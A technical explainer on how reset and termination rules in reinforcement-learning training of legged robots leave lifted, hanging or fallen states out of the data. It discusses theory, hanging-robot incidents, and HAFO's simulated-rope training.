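if nothing resisted the push. That is close to the largest push per axis that Rudin and colleagues used in training. A simulated character that senses its own state perfectly has an easier task than a real robot, but the result suggests that moderate robustness to pushes does not depend on pushing the robot in training.

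### Moments without ground contact

The standing reset can also produce a brief fall. The preset height has to leave the feet clear of the floor, because simulators push overlapping bodies apart, sometimes violently. If the feet start 5 centimetres up, the robot falls for

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.05}{9.81}}\approx0.10\ \text{s},$$

or five control steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, that is half a per cent of the data.

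Jumps and fast gaits can add a few more moments in the air, though Unitree's reward discourages large jumps by penalising vertical movement of the trunk. A developer could also push the robot upwards at 2 metres per second, which would lift it about 20 centimetres and keep it in the air for 0.4 seconds, or 20 control steps.

None of these moments closely resembles being carried. In free fall, the trunk and legs accelerate downwards together, so the legs put almost no load on the hip joints. When someone holds the trunk, the full weight of the legs hangs from those joints. A falling robot also lands within a fraction of a second. A policy can learn from these samples to prepare for touchdown, but they include no case where commands continue for several seconds without the feet touching the ground.

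### Starting in the middle of a motion

Developers using motion tracking can take other starting states from the recorded motion. In reference state initialisation, the simulator picks a random moment of the recording and gives the character the pose and velocity from that moment. A walking character may start in mid-stride, with one foot in the air and its trunk moving forwards. Peng and colleagues used this method for their animated characters and note that earlier work on two-dimensional walking and on object manipulation had used similar methods.

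DeepMimic uses a backflip to explain why episodes should start at different points in the reference motion. If every episode starts with the character standing, it has to learn the jump before it can practise the landing. But a character that cannot land gets a lower total reward for jumping than for staying on the ground, so the algorithm discourages the jump. The character is also unlikely to complete a rotation by chance, because small errors at take-off ruin the flip. Until it has experienced a full rotation, it cannot learn that one earns a high reward.

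Starting episodes at random frames removes both obstacles. Some episodes begin just before touchdown, so the character learns to land from the first minutes of training. Others begin mid-rotation. As the critic learns to predict high rewards from these states, training starts to favor attempts to jump.

### What happens without each rule

Peng and colleagues tested the two rules by removing them one at a time. They trained a simulated humanoid on a backflip, a sideflip, a spinning kick and a walk. One version used both rules, one started every episode from a fixed state, and one ran every episode for the full 20 seconds even if the character fell. They then evaluated all versions from a fixed start and without early termination. Scores range from 0, the lowest possible reward, to 1, the highest.

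| Skill | Both rules | Fixed start | No early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

The videos show that, with a fixed start, the character never learned the full backflip and instead made a small backward hop while staying upright. The scores differ little, with the fixed-start version losing 0.06 on the backflip and doing slightly better on the kick. Most of the movement in the backflip clip takes place near the ground, so a character that imitates those parts well can score 0.730 without the flip.

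Removing early termination cuts the scores for the three acrobatic skills by more than half. Peng and colleagues describe characters that fell and then mimed the motion while lying on the ground. This still earned reward because 75 per cent of the imitation score depends on joint angles and joint speeds, which a character can partly match in any position. The training data contained plenty of time on the ground, but the characters learned to mime the clip there. Adding fallen states to the data teaches a robot to stand up only if standing up earns more reward than the alternatives.

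For walking, neither rule made a noticeable difference. The version without early termination scored 0.974, against 0.980 with both rules, even though its early training must have included many falls. This weakens the case that a walking policy can't learn unless episodes end at a fall. The evidence is limited, because most of the figures come from one training run per setting, though Peng and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across several runs. Their character also had a recorded walk to copy, and most robots trained to follow velocity commands don't have one.

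### The recording sets the limits

Reference state initialisation takes its starting states from the clip. Peng and colleagues also trained characters on clips of crawling and of getting up from face-down and face-up positions. The get-up clips last 3.28 and 4.02 seconds, and episodes start at random frames, so the character may begin on the floor, halfway up or nearly standing. A developer can therefore have a robot practise on the ground by choosing a clip that begins there.

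If the clip shows only walking, the same method produces only walking poses. Yang and colleagues, for example, started their Valkyrie humanoid from joint angles in human walking recordings, which gave more varied starts than a single standing pose.

Even an unusual pose in a clip covers only a narrow set of states. For part of the 1.75-second backflip clip, the character is upside down, off the ground and spinning fast. The policy also receives a number indicating how far the motion has progressed. A robot that someone holds upside down would have the same gravity reading but no spin, and its situation would match no point in the motion. Practice at the backflip therefore gives little basis for predicting what the policy would do there.

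Choosing all frames with equal probability also spends much of the training on parts that the robot has already mastered. An alternative is to choose start frames by failure rate. The developer divides the clip into $N$ segments, records the share $f_i$ of attempts that fail in each and draws the next starting segment with probability

$$p_i=(1-\lambda)\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}+\frac{\lambda}{N}.$$

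The second term gives every segment a minimum share, so that the robot does not forget the easy parts. Suppose the robot fails 40 per cent of the time on two of a clip's ten segments and 5 per cent of the time on the other eight. With $\lambda=0.2$, the two hard segments receive 57 per cent of the starts instead of 20, but every start still comes from the clip.

Rofunc applies a similar idea to terrain. When an episode ends, it moves a robot to a harder patch if the robot covered more than half the length of its current one, and to an easier patch if the robot covered less than a quarter of the distance it would have covered at its commanded velocity. In both cases, the robot still starts the next episode in the standing pose.

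For robots without recordings, Yang and colleagues list two other options, which are to start from hand-designed poses or from selected states of earlier episodes. Reusing earlier states can give a robot more practice at rare stumbles, but if a termination rule removes every fall, there are no states on the ground to reuse.

No software command can put a real robot back on its feet after a fall. One method for training on real robots therefore trains a second policy alongside the first to return the robot to a starting state. The robot has to learn the reset that a simulator performs automatically.

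## Which states the training data contain and which they lack

Together, the reset and the termination conditions limit the data to states that a robot can reach from a starting pose without breaking a rule on the way. In symbols, the network can receive a reading from state $s$ only if there is a path

$$s_0\to s_1\to\dots\to s_n=s,\qquad \rho(s_0)>0,\qquad s_i\notin\mathcal{T}\ \text{for every } i,$$

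where each arrow is a step that the simulated physics, the policy's actions or a random push can produce. The condition covers the whole path. A robot that has rolled down a bank and come to rest upright may break no rule at that moment, but the roll would already have ended the episode.

### Three causes of absence

The training data lack lying and inverted robots because the episode ends when a robot falls. They also lack lifted, hanging and pinned robots, because nothing in the simulation puts a robot in those states.

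Removing every termination condition would add time on the ground to the data, but the data would still lack states in which the robot is lifted, suspended from a strap or has a leg pinned, because a robot that starts out standing cannot get into them by itself. To include those states, the developer has to add a strap, apply a sustained force or start the robot in mid-air.

Zhang, Yu and Li (2021), in *Accessibility-Based Clustering for Efficient Learning of Locomotion Skills*, offer a measure of how easily one state leads to another:

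$$\mathrm{access}(s_i,s_j)=e^{-t(s_i,s_j)},$$

where $t$ is the shortest time, in seconds, that the robot needs to get from $s_i$ to $s_j$. A transition of half a second scores 0.61, one of three seconds scores 0.05, and an impossible one scores 0. The measure depends on direction, because a standing robot falls easily while a lying robot struggles to stand. On this scale, the step from standing to lying scores high and only the termination rule keeps it out of the data. The step from standing to hanging scores 0 in a simulation without a strap.

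Even a deliberately broad collection of poses can leave out lifted robots. To find starting poses for fall recovery, Zhang and colleagues dropped a simulated Bittle, a small quadruped, from 35 centimetres with random tilts and joint angles. They kept the final pose only if the robot came to rest within two seconds and was practically touching the ground, which gave them 2,400 poses. The collection therefore includes many poses of the robot lying down but none of it hanging in the air. That suits their purpose, but a developer who wanted to cover all unusual states would still need poses of lifted robots.

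A third group of states may appear in the data in an unrealistic form. A simulator calculates contact only for body parts that have a collision shape, and a developer can save computing time by keeping only the shapes on the feet. The trunk of a falling robot then sinks through the floor. A contact rule for the trunk never applies, because the simulator registers no contact. If the developer also removes the tilt limit so that the robot can practise on the ground, the data will contain robots whose thighs and trunk overlap the floor. The policy could learn leg movements that a real floor would block.

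Soft materials cause a similar problem. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulators of the time as severely limited in representing yielding contact, slippage and crumbling ground. A strap that stretches and twists, or a hand that grips and gives way, is hard to simulate for the same reason.

The causes can also combine. The table shows how they apply to a quadruped under Unitree's settings, which end an episode at a large tilt or at almost any trunk contact.

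| State | Does a rule end the episode? | Can a standing robot get there? | What the developer would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on its side or back | yes | yes, by falling | termination conditions |
| Lying on its belly | yes | yes, by collapsing | termination conditions |
| Hanging upright | only if the strap counts as trunk contact | no | add a strap or an upward force |
| Carried on its side | yes | no | both |
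| Standing with one leg held | no | no | add a force or a constraint on the leg |
| Trunk pressed to the floor | yes | no | both |

Every row also depends on accurate contact modeling. Relaxing the termination conditions is usually the smaller change, since the robot then reaches the excluded states by itself. Lifted and pinned states, however, appear only if someone thinks to include them.

### What the code passes to the network

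The reset comes before the observation, as the mjlab source code shows, so the policy never receives a reading from a robot that has broken a termination rule.

Isaac Orbit, the predecessor of Isaac Lab, uses the same order. According to a comment in its code, it computes observations after the reset so that they are correct for the robots that have just restarted. *Case Study*, a set of notes on the older LeggedGym framework, lists the steps in this order too.

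The gap shows up in other software that connects to these simulators. PyTorch's documentation describes a connector for Isaac Lab that can keep the reading from after the reset and put NaN ("not a number") in place of the missing final reading.

Some policies receive recent readings as well as the current one. The simulators keep these readings from carrying traces of a fall into the next episode. mjlab resets its observation and action components along with the robot, and LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot.py* describes a reset that clears the record of past actions.

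### How much falling the data contain

A rough calculation shows how little of the data comes from falls. Treat the robot as a point mass on top of a massless rod of length $\ell=0.3$ metres, with its lower end fixed to the ground. If $\theta$ is the angle from the vertical, the rod topples according to

$$\ddot\theta=\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta.$$

For small angles $\sin\theta\approx\theta$, and a rod that starts at rest at angle $\theta_0$ follows

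$$\theta(t)=\theta_0\cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/\ell}\right).$$

The time it needs to reach an angle $\theta_1$ is therefore

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{g}}\;\operatorname{arcosh}\frac{\theta_1}{\theta_0}.$$

By this approximation, a fall from a slight lean of 0.1 radians to Unitree's tilt limit of 0.8 radians takes $0.175\times2.77=0.48$ seconds, compared with 0.49 seconds by the exact equation. At 50 control steps a second, that is about 24 of the 1,000 steps in a full episode.

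Now suppose that 2 per cent of episodes end in a fall. The share of the data that shows falling is about

$$0.02\times\frac{24}{1000}\approx0.05\ \text{per cent}.$$

At that rate, a batch of 98,304 samples, the size used in the ANYmal training run, contains fewer than 50 samples from about two falls. The rod would take another 0.13 seconds, or about six control steps, to fall from the tilt limit to the floor. The data include none of those steps and nothing that happens on the ground.

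In the model, the rod turns at 4.4 radians a second close to the limit, or about 5 degrees per control step, so the steepest tilt that the policy receives during such a fall is between 41 and 46 degrees. In mjlab the steepest tilt can be slightly greater, because the termination check uses body positions that are one physics increment old. With increments of 5 milliseconds, the rod could pass the limit by about one degree before the check detects it.

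The model is crude because a real robot has heavy legs and moves them to catch itself, which can slow the fall or change its direction. If a push gives the mass an extra 0.5 metres per second at the start, the mass reaches the limit sooner, in about 0.25 seconds, or 13 steps. A taller robot falls more slowly, and a rod of 0.78 metres takes about 39 steps. The fall rate of 2 per cent is also an assumption, and the true rate is far higher early in training. But even if the estimate for a trained robot is too low by a factor of three, falling would still make up less than 0.2 per cent of the data.

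### What the network does outside its data

A policy network produces joint commands for any input. It has no separate output for "unknown", so a robot on its back gets 12 or 29 target angles just as a walking robot does. If the training data contain no similar states, those angles depend only on the network's random initial weights and on side effects of training it to walk.

The critic has the same gap, so it extrapolates its value estimates for a robot lying on the ground from robots that were still upright. This doesn't directly affect the finished robot, which runs without the critic, but it matters when developers use the critic for other purposes. Yang and colleagues mention a low critic value as a makeshift test for failed states. The test makes sense for states covered by the critic's training data. Far from those states, the estimate could be high or low, so the test might classify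 a robot in an unusual position as healthy.

The timing of adding fallen states also matters. If a developer adds them to a training run that has already produced a good walker, the critic has not yet been trained on those states. The first advantages computed for them therefore compare actual rewards with value estimates that have never been corrected.

Scaling can push unusual readings further away from the familiar ones. LeggedGym-Ex multiplies each type of reading by a fixed factor before it reaches the network. Other training code can scale by the data instead, subtracting the average $\mu$ of each reading and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

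$$\hat x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The vertical gravity reading stays close to −1 while a robot walks. If its average is −0.995 and its standard deviation is 0.01, nearly all training values lie between −3 and 3 after scaling, while an inverted robot's reading of +1 becomes about 200. Software can clip such extremes, but the network then receives the same value for a robot on its side as for one on its back.

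How strongly the output reacts depends partly on the network's design. Many networks are built from linear or nearly linear pieces, so their outputs can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. The networks that Lee and colleagues trained use the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs and so limits the output. This limit prevents extreme commands, but the commands the network does produce may still be inappropriate.

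A state can also be new even though each reading is ordinary. With a stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian, a knee that carries 6 newton-metres stops 0.3 radians short of its target. When the robot hangs from a strap, most of that gap disappears. The policy receives both the joint angle and its own previous output, so its inputs contain information about the missing load. But during training, the legs were always loaded when the trunk stayed level for seconds, so the network had no reason to learn how to respond to a level trunk with unloaded legs.

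### How a hanging robot could start to swing

Without ground under the robot, a policy's normal corrections could become a disturbance. This is a hypothesis based on the control scheme and basic mechanics.

When a person hangs a robot from a strap with the policy running, the body swings slightly. The gravity reading shows a tilt and the gyroscope shows a rotation. In training, these readings together came at the start of a fall, and the policy was rewarded for moving the legs so that the feet would catch the body. It moves the legs the same way when the robot is hanging. There is no ground to push back and bring the trunk upright, but because the legs have mass, accelerating them in one direction turns the trunk in the other. This changes the readings, and the policy corrects again.

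Whether the swing grows depends on timing, as it does for a child on a playground swing. Let $\varphi$ be the trunk's tilt, $J$ its resistance to rotation, $c$ the friction and $k$ the strength with which gravity pulls it back to the middle. Suppose the leg movements produce a torque that opposes the tilt but arrives late by a short delay $d$:

$$J\ddot\varphi+c\,\dot\varphi+k\,\varphi=-a\,\varphi(t-d)\approx-a\,\varphi+a\,d\,\dot\varphi.$$

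Collecting the terms gives

$$J\ddot\varphi+(c-a\,d)\,\dot\varphi+(k+a)\,\varphi=0.$$

If $a\,d$ is larger than $c$, the effective friction is negative and each swing is larger than the last. Some delay is unavoidable because the policy acts only every 20 milliseconds and the legs take time to move. But a policy that reacts mainly to rotation speed could just as well damp the swing. If the robot hangs still, its readings resemble those of standing still, and the policy may hold the standing pose.

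Velocity estimates could create a second loop. Some policies need the body's velocity as an input, which Lee and colleagues estimated on the real robot from inertial measurements and the movement of the leg joints. Such estimates usually assume that weight-bearing feet stay in place. If the software wrongly treats a dangling foot as planted, a leg swinging backwards at 0.5 metres per second produces an estimate that the body is moving forwards at that speed. The policy would then correct for a movement that never happened. Unitree's quadruped policies do not receive this input, so the second loop could not occur in them in this form.

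An engineer could test this explanation by giving the hanging robot the same small push twice, once with the policy running and once with the joints locked, and recording how fast the swing dies down. If it dies down equally fast both times, the policy is not adding energy to it, and the explanation is wrong.

### What the theory guarantees

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, make the problem of missing states precise by distinguishing the distribution of states where training starts, $\mu$, from the distribution of states from which the finished policy has to perform, here called $\nu$. For a legged robot, $\mu$ could be the standing reset and $\nu$ a set of poses on the floor.

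They consider a policy $\pi$ that training can hardly improve any further. Averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits when it starts from $\mu$, even the best choice of actions would bring an advantage of less than $\varepsilon$. Their theorem then limits how far $\pi$ can fall short of an optimal policy $\pi^*$ when both start from $\nu$:

$$\eta_\nu(\pi^*)-\eta_\nu(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\nu}(s)}{d^{\pi}_{\mu}(s)}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\nu}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

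$\eta_\nu$ is the average value from the starting states $\nu$, scaled to lie between zero and $R$, the largest possible reward for one step. The guarantees of Agarwal and colleagues also depend on the second fraction. The first fraction divides by how often training visits a state instead of how often training starts there.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.001R$, the shortfall is at most 10 per cent of $R$ if training visits every state at least as often as an optimal policy would. If training visits one important state only a tenth as often as an optimal policy would, the limit rises to 100 per cent of $R$, which even the worst policy satisfies.

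The ratio is much worse for getting up from the floor. If an optimal policy needs one second to stand up, the discount factor gives that second about 40 per cent of the total weight. Even if the same states made up 0.05 per cent of the training data, the ratio would be at least 0.395/0.0005, or about 800. If they never occur, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) states more generally that such a ratio is finite only if training gives some probability to every state that matters. Starting episodes uniformly across all states would keep the ratio below the number of states.

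An infinite bound means that success in training does not guarantee success from the new state, though the policy may still do well there by luck or because the state resembles a familiar one. The theorem also assumes that the physics stay the same and only the starting states differ. This fits a robot on the floor if its episodes can continue there. A strap adds forces, so the theorem applies to a robot on a strap only if the simulation includes the strap.

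Natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, avoids this problem when the policy is a table with an entry for every state and the gradient is known exactly. Agarwal and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps, whatever the starting distribution, because the rescaling cancels the weight that common states normally have. But if a simulator never puts the robot on its back, there is no way to measure which actions are good there. When a restricted class of policies replaces the table, their result again includes the ratio, multiplied by the approximation error.

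Kakade and Langford also describe how slowly a policy can find a useful state by chance. In their example, a policy moves along a row of 50 positions, where two of three actions lead left and one leads right, towards a goal. If it acts at random, it needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until then it receives no information about which way to change. Starting some attempts near the goal would solve the problem. A robot that has to learn to stand up by moving its joints at random may face a similar obstacle, although these figures would not apply to it.

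Their second example, which has two states, shows that learning can itself remove a state from the data. At first the program spends 20 per cent of its time in the second state. As it gets better at collecting reward in the first, it visits the second less often, until the share falls to one in ten million. Progress then nearly stops, because finding the better solution requires learning in the state the program now rarely visits. In a run of 147 million control steps, the length of the ANYmal training, that share would be about 15 samples. The training data for a walking policy can lose severe stumbles in the same way, even without a rule that ends the episode.

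As a remedy, Kakade and Langford propose starting training from a wider range of states, guided by what is known about where a good policy would go. They caution that if the class of policies is too limited to be good everywhere, this wider range can reduce performance from the original starting states. Mixing in some of the original starting states allows performance from them to improve too.

### When policies cope with new conditions

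Learned walking policies sometimes succeed well outside their training conditions. Lee and colleagues trained a controller for the ANYmal robot that used no cameras or other terrain sensors, in a simulation that contained only rigid hills, steps and stairs. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, moss, thick vegetation and running water. In a robotics competition, two robots completed four 60-minute missions without a controller failure.

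They also attached a 10-kilogram load, about 23 per cent of the robot's weight, which they had never simulated. The robot still climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres. An earlier, hand-designed controller could not climb any of the tested steps with the load.

The controller's best-known behaviour is a reflex for trapped feet, which no one programmed. When a front foot hits the side of a step, the robot lifts it higher on the next swing. The front feet rose at most 12.9 and 13.6 centimetres on flat ground, but up to 22.5 and 18.5 centimetres after hitting a step 16.8 centimetres high.

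The reflex responds to a state that was in the training data. Lee and colleagues state that the policy experiences trapped feet during training on one of the three terrain types, which consisted of square blocks with random heights. The robot also reacted to a blow against the middle of its shin, for which a reflex triggered by foot contact would have failed, but the simulation registered and penalised shin contacts too. The reflex therefore shows that training can produce a useful response without instructions when the state is in the data, but it is not evidence about states that are absent.

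The training method made such difficult moments common by repeatedly choosing terrain on which the robot moved in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 metres per second for 50 to 90 per cent of the time. The terrain became harder as the robot improved, so stumbles did not fade from the data as they would on a flat floor. A version trained on randomly chosen terrain had significantly lower success rates.

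Mud, snow and the extra load are the real cases of generalisation, and a further experiment suggests why the policy could handle them. Lee and colleagues trained a second network to translate the policy's internal signals into physical quantities. The signals translated to a downward force when the robot carried the load on its back, a force against the direction of travel in dense vegetation, and low friction on a wet whiteboard. The simulation had included external forces and slippery ground, so the policy had already learned to handle the effects of the new conditions.

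The policy also benefited from using two seconds of past readings, long enough to distinguish a trapped foot from a passing disturbance. When a sideways force of 50 newtons acted on a simulated robot for five seconds, the version with this memory drifted 35.5 per cent less than one that received only the latest reading.

These results suggest that a robot can handle a new situation when its sensor readings resemble familiar ones and the familiar response is also the right one. Walking in snow meets both conditions. The feet slip and sink, which produces readings similar to familiar ones, and continuing to step while balancing the trunk still works. An upside-down robot does not meet the first condition because its gravity reading is far outside the training data, so there is little basis for predicting how it will move.

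A hanging robot is harder to judge because its sensor readings can stay close to those of standing or stumbling, yet catching a fall is the wrong response when there is no floor to step on. Similarly, when someone grips a robot's leg, the joint readings may at first resemble those of a foot caught on a step, and the trained response is to pull the foot higher. That frees a foot from a step, but against a firm grip the joints can't reach their target angles, so the motors keep pulling.

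Lee and colleagues give an example of the same limit. Their robot will walk off a cliff if told to. Until a foot comes down past the edge, the policy gets only sensor readings it has handled many times.

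## Robots that are lifted, hung or pinned

In July 2025, Cix Liv of the robot-combat company REK posted a video of a Unitree humanoid hanging from a crane and flailing its arms and legs so hard that the crane fell over. Liv explained in a follow-up post that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" (Futurism, 2025). A full-body policy controls the arms as well as the legs, which would explain why all four limbs moved.

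Liv's explanation fits the hypothesis that balance corrections can make a hanging robot swing harder, but it is his own account. He also had a financial motive, since he asked viewers to make the video go viral so that he could pay for repairs. Futurism could not tell whether the clip was a publicity stunt, and Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, notes that nobody had independently verified it. The two reports also disagree about the model, which Futurism identifies as a G1 and Ngo as the larger H1.

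In a later article, Futurism (2025) relays an interview that Liv gave to the journalist Ashlee Vance at REK's warehouse in San Francisco, where the company keeps its robots hanging from frames. Liv again blamed the lack of ground contact. Both accounts come from Liv, so the interview doesn't strengthen the evidence.

### The H1 video from May 2025

An earlier video shows a humanoid, probably an H1, swinging its limbs close to two workers while attached to a crane by a cable. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* gives the H1's weight as 47 kilograms and its maximum joint torque as 360 newton-metres. Half a metre from the joint, that torque produces a force of 720 newtons, enough to injure someone badly.

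No one has confirmed the cause, and Unitree had not replied to New Atlas when its article appeared. Reports also differ on the setting. Ngo places the incident in a Chinese factory, Boing Boing describes the clip as purported security footage of a training session, and a YouTube channel cited by New Atlas thought it showed preparations for a public demonstration.

The same channel suggested that the cable holding the robot by its head disturbed its balance and triggered the movements it would make in a fall. New Atlas also suggests that the workers may have run a program that did not execute as expected.

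The first theory resembles Liv's explanation, but it is hard to treat the two videos as the same failure because, according to Boing Boing, this robot stopped moving once a worker pulled the crane back and it hung in the air. If missing ground contact had caused the thrashing, lifting the robot should not have ended it, unless someone switched the robot off at that moment or a safety function cut in. The thrashing may also have come from a cable pulling on the robot while its feet still touched the floor, which is a different state from hanging freely.

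### Why operators put the feet down first

Developers normally avoid running a walking policy while the robot is hanging in the air. *HAFO* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on humanoids under strong external forces, describes the usual start-up order. The operator lowers the robot on a rope until its feet touch the ground, adjusts its posture, starts the policy and then releases the rope.

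Software guides give much the same order. *trackerLabDeploy unitree*, a third-party guide for Unitree robots, begins with the joints limp. The operator presses a button to move them to their default angles, lowers the hoist until the feet touch the ground and only then starts motion control. Fourier's script for its GR2 humanoid waits for the operator to confirm that the robot is standing firmly before the walking policy takes over. In *unitree rl lab*, Unitree's own training software, even a simulated G1 starts out held up by an elastic band. The user makes it stand, lowers its feet to the ground, starts the policy and then switches the band off.

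This order recreates the standing reset that began the robot's training episodes, so the policy's first sensor readings are among the most common in its training data.

Before the policy starts, a simpler controller holds the joints at fixed target angles. These targets stay the same even if the robot swings on its rope, so the controller cannot respond to the swing with new leg movements, as the policy could once it is active.

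The last step also matters, because a taut rope takes weight off the feet. If the rope pulls upwards with a force $T$, the feet press on the floor with only $mg-T$, where $m$ is the robot's mass. With a friction coefficient $\mu$, the largest horizontal acceleration that the feet can give the body is

$$a_{\max}=\mu g\left(1-\frac{T}{mg}\right).$$

If the friction coefficient is 0.6 and the rope carries three quarters of the robot's weight, the feet grip only as well as they would without a rope on a floor with a coefficient of 0.15. Unitree's quadruped settings keep the coefficient at 0.3 or above in training. The rope also changes the load on every leg joint, so a half-hanging robot can be in an unfamiliar state even when it is upright with both feet on the ground. Dong and colleagues note that a rope that keeps pulling during start-up easily makes the robot unstable.

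Some researchers leave the rope attached for the whole experiment. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) describes tests in which a G1 copied movements from AI-generated videos while anchored to a gantry for safety. A slack rope has almost no effect on the robot, so the robot enters a state outside the policy's training data only when a fall pulls the rope tight.

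### Automatic lift detection

A robot can also switch to another controller when it leaves the ground. Unitree's *Guidelines for Installation and Use of Protective Brackets/ Ropes*, a manual for one of its quadrupeds, says that the robot enters a fall protection mode if someone lifts it while it is standing or walking, or if it drops from a height.

According to the manual, a developer who wants to command individual joints, which Unitree calls low-level control, should hang the robot high enough that its straightened legs cannot reach the floor. While it hangs, low-level commands work but high-level commands, such as walking, are not supported. When the developer takes the robot off the hook and sets it down gently, it automatically enters its standing mode and then accepts high-level commands.

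For high-level work, the Chinese text recommends two ropes that stay slack while the robot walks but are short enough to stop a fall with the body about 20 centimetres above the ground. The manual also warns that pressing the emergency stop without the ropes can seriously damage the robot.

The quadruped has force sensors in its feet, which could help it detect a lift, but the manual does not explain how the detection works. According to the manual, the software uses the position of the feet at start-up to determine whether the robot is on the ground or in the air. If a hanging robot's feet are too close to its body, the software runs the ground procedure and the robot fails to start correctly. Unitree therefore tells users to let the legs hang down naturally.

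A detector that relied only on foot forces would also have to distinguish a lift from a jump. To ignore a 20-centimetre hop, the software would have to wait more than 0.4 seconds before reacting. During a lift, the walking policy would issue over 20 commands in that time. A shorter wait would mean fewer commands but could interrupt a jump.

Switching controllers limits what the walking policy can do in states it wasn't trained on. But it doesn't help a robot that has to keep working while hanging, such as one that cleans windows from a rope.

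### Adding a rope to the simulation

Dong and colleagues wanted a humanoid to do exactly that. HAFO puts the missing state into training by attaching a virtual spring and damper to the simulated robot. In one dimension, the robot's motion follows

$$m\ddot x=K_p(x_{\text{des}}-x)+K_d(\dot x_{\text{des}}-\dot x)+f_{\text{ext}},$$

where $x$ is the height of the pelvis, $x_{\text{des}}$ the height to which the spring pulls it, $K_p$ the stiffness and $K_d$ the damping. The term $f_{\text{ext}}$ covers all other forces, including gravity and the push of the ground. The simulator lifts the robot by raising $x_{\text{des}}$.

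When the robot is at rest, the spring and the ground together carry its weight:

$$K_p(x_{\text{des}}-x)+N=mg.$$

$N$ is the force of the ground on the feet. As $x_{\text{des}}$ rises, $N$ shrinks, and the robot leaves the ground when $N$ reaches zero. For a 35-kilogram robot and a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, both chosen for illustration, this happens when the target is 17 centimetres above the pelvis. After that, raising the target by a centimetre raises the robot by a centimetre.

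Without damping, the same robot would bob up and down about once every 0.8 seconds. Dong and colleagues compared a spring with and without a damper and saw marked oscillations without it. A policy trained on the undamped version would have had to compensate for motion caused by the simulated rope's poor design.

The spring force increases gradually during training, which is known as a curriculum. At low forces, the spring takes some weight off the legs while the feet stay on the ground, so the robots practise being partly supported before they hang freely. The simulation also varies where the force acts, how it cycles and when it cuts out. When the force cuts out suddenly, the robot returns to the ground, which adds landings to the training data.

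HAFO uses two policies at once. One controls 15 joints in the legs and waist and follows velocity commands. The other controls the 14 arm joints and follows recorded human movements with limited corrections. Both receive readings from the whole body, but neither receives the spring force. Because the training data includes suspension, the networks can learn to use the small differences in these readings between a hanging and a standing robot.

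### A different reward in the air

HAFO also changes what the leg policy earns when the spring pulls. With no spring force, it receives up to 2 points for matching the commanded speed along each horizontal axis and up to 6 for matching the commanded turning speed. With any spring force, these rewards stop and another one applies:

$$r_{\text{still}}=3\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q_{\text{lower}}-q_{\text{default}}\rVert^2}{0.25}\right).$$

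The robot receives a reward for keeping its lower-body joints at their default angles. If all 15 joints are 0.1 radians away from those angles, the reward falls from 3 to 1.65. At 0.3 radians each, it is almost zero, so a robot that kicks loses nearly all of this reward. The reward for arm movements applies throughout, which lets the robot work with its hands while its legs keep still.

If the simulation had added the spring and kept the walking reward, the robot might have learned to swing. HAFO scores the speed along each horizontal axis with the same formula as the ANYmal set-up, so a robot that hangs still from a rope when commanded to walk forwards at 0.5 metres per second earns 0.37 of the maximum for forward speed. If it swings back and forth with a peak speed of 0.5 metres per second, it matches the command once per swing, and its average rises to about 0.46. On a rope 1.5 metres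 long, a swing of 20 centimetres in each direction would reach that speed. Penalties for torque or abrupt movement could cancel the gain, but the velocity term by itself rewards swinging more than hanging still. Hours of practice at hanging could then make the robot better at swinging, which its developers wanted to prevent.

HAFO's switch responds to any spring force, however small, so a robot gets no reward for following a walking command even when its feet still carry most of its weight. The leg policy therefore has no incentive to walk while the robot is attached to a slightly taut rope, although a safety rope could produce that situation.

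### HAFO's results

Dong and colleagues trained the policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested them in another, MuJoCo, so that success could not depend on the quirks of one simulator. For suspension, they measured how much the actions changed over time and how far the arm joints were from their targets. Lower is better for both measures.

| Version | Action change | Arm error (radians) |
|---|---|---|
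| Full HAFO | 0.38 ± 0.16 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
| HAFO without force training | 4.52 ± 1.77 | 1.16 ± 0.66 |
| HAFO with only the leg policy | 1.60 ± 0.49 | 0.27 ± 0.24 |
| Baseline: learned legs, arms without feedback | 2.49 ± 2.38 | 0.27 ± 0.11 |
| Baseline: learned legs, upper body fixed in training | 5.66 ± 4.50 | 0.29 ± 0.15 |

The paper's text swaps the table's two columns, giving 0.38 as the arm error and 0.20 as the smoothness value. The table's headings are almost certainly right, because if the text were right, the version without force training would have an average arm error of 4.52 radians (259 degrees), which is implausible for a robot's joints.

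Without force training, the action change was about 12 times as large. The baselines also varied widely. One had a mean of 2.49 and a spread of 2.38, which suggests that the same policy can make a robot move fairly gently in one suspended test and violently in another.

The arms of the version without force training also strayed much further than arms that replayed target angles without feedback. A learned arm policy can respond to the swinging of the body, but if the robot never hung during training, the policy's corrections may increase the error.

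The comparison mixes the effect of the new states with the effect of a new reward. The reward for keeping still applies only when the virtual spring pulls on the robot, so removing the spring from training removes both the practice at hanging and the reward for keeping still. Separating the two effects would require a version trained with the spring but with only the original walking rewards.

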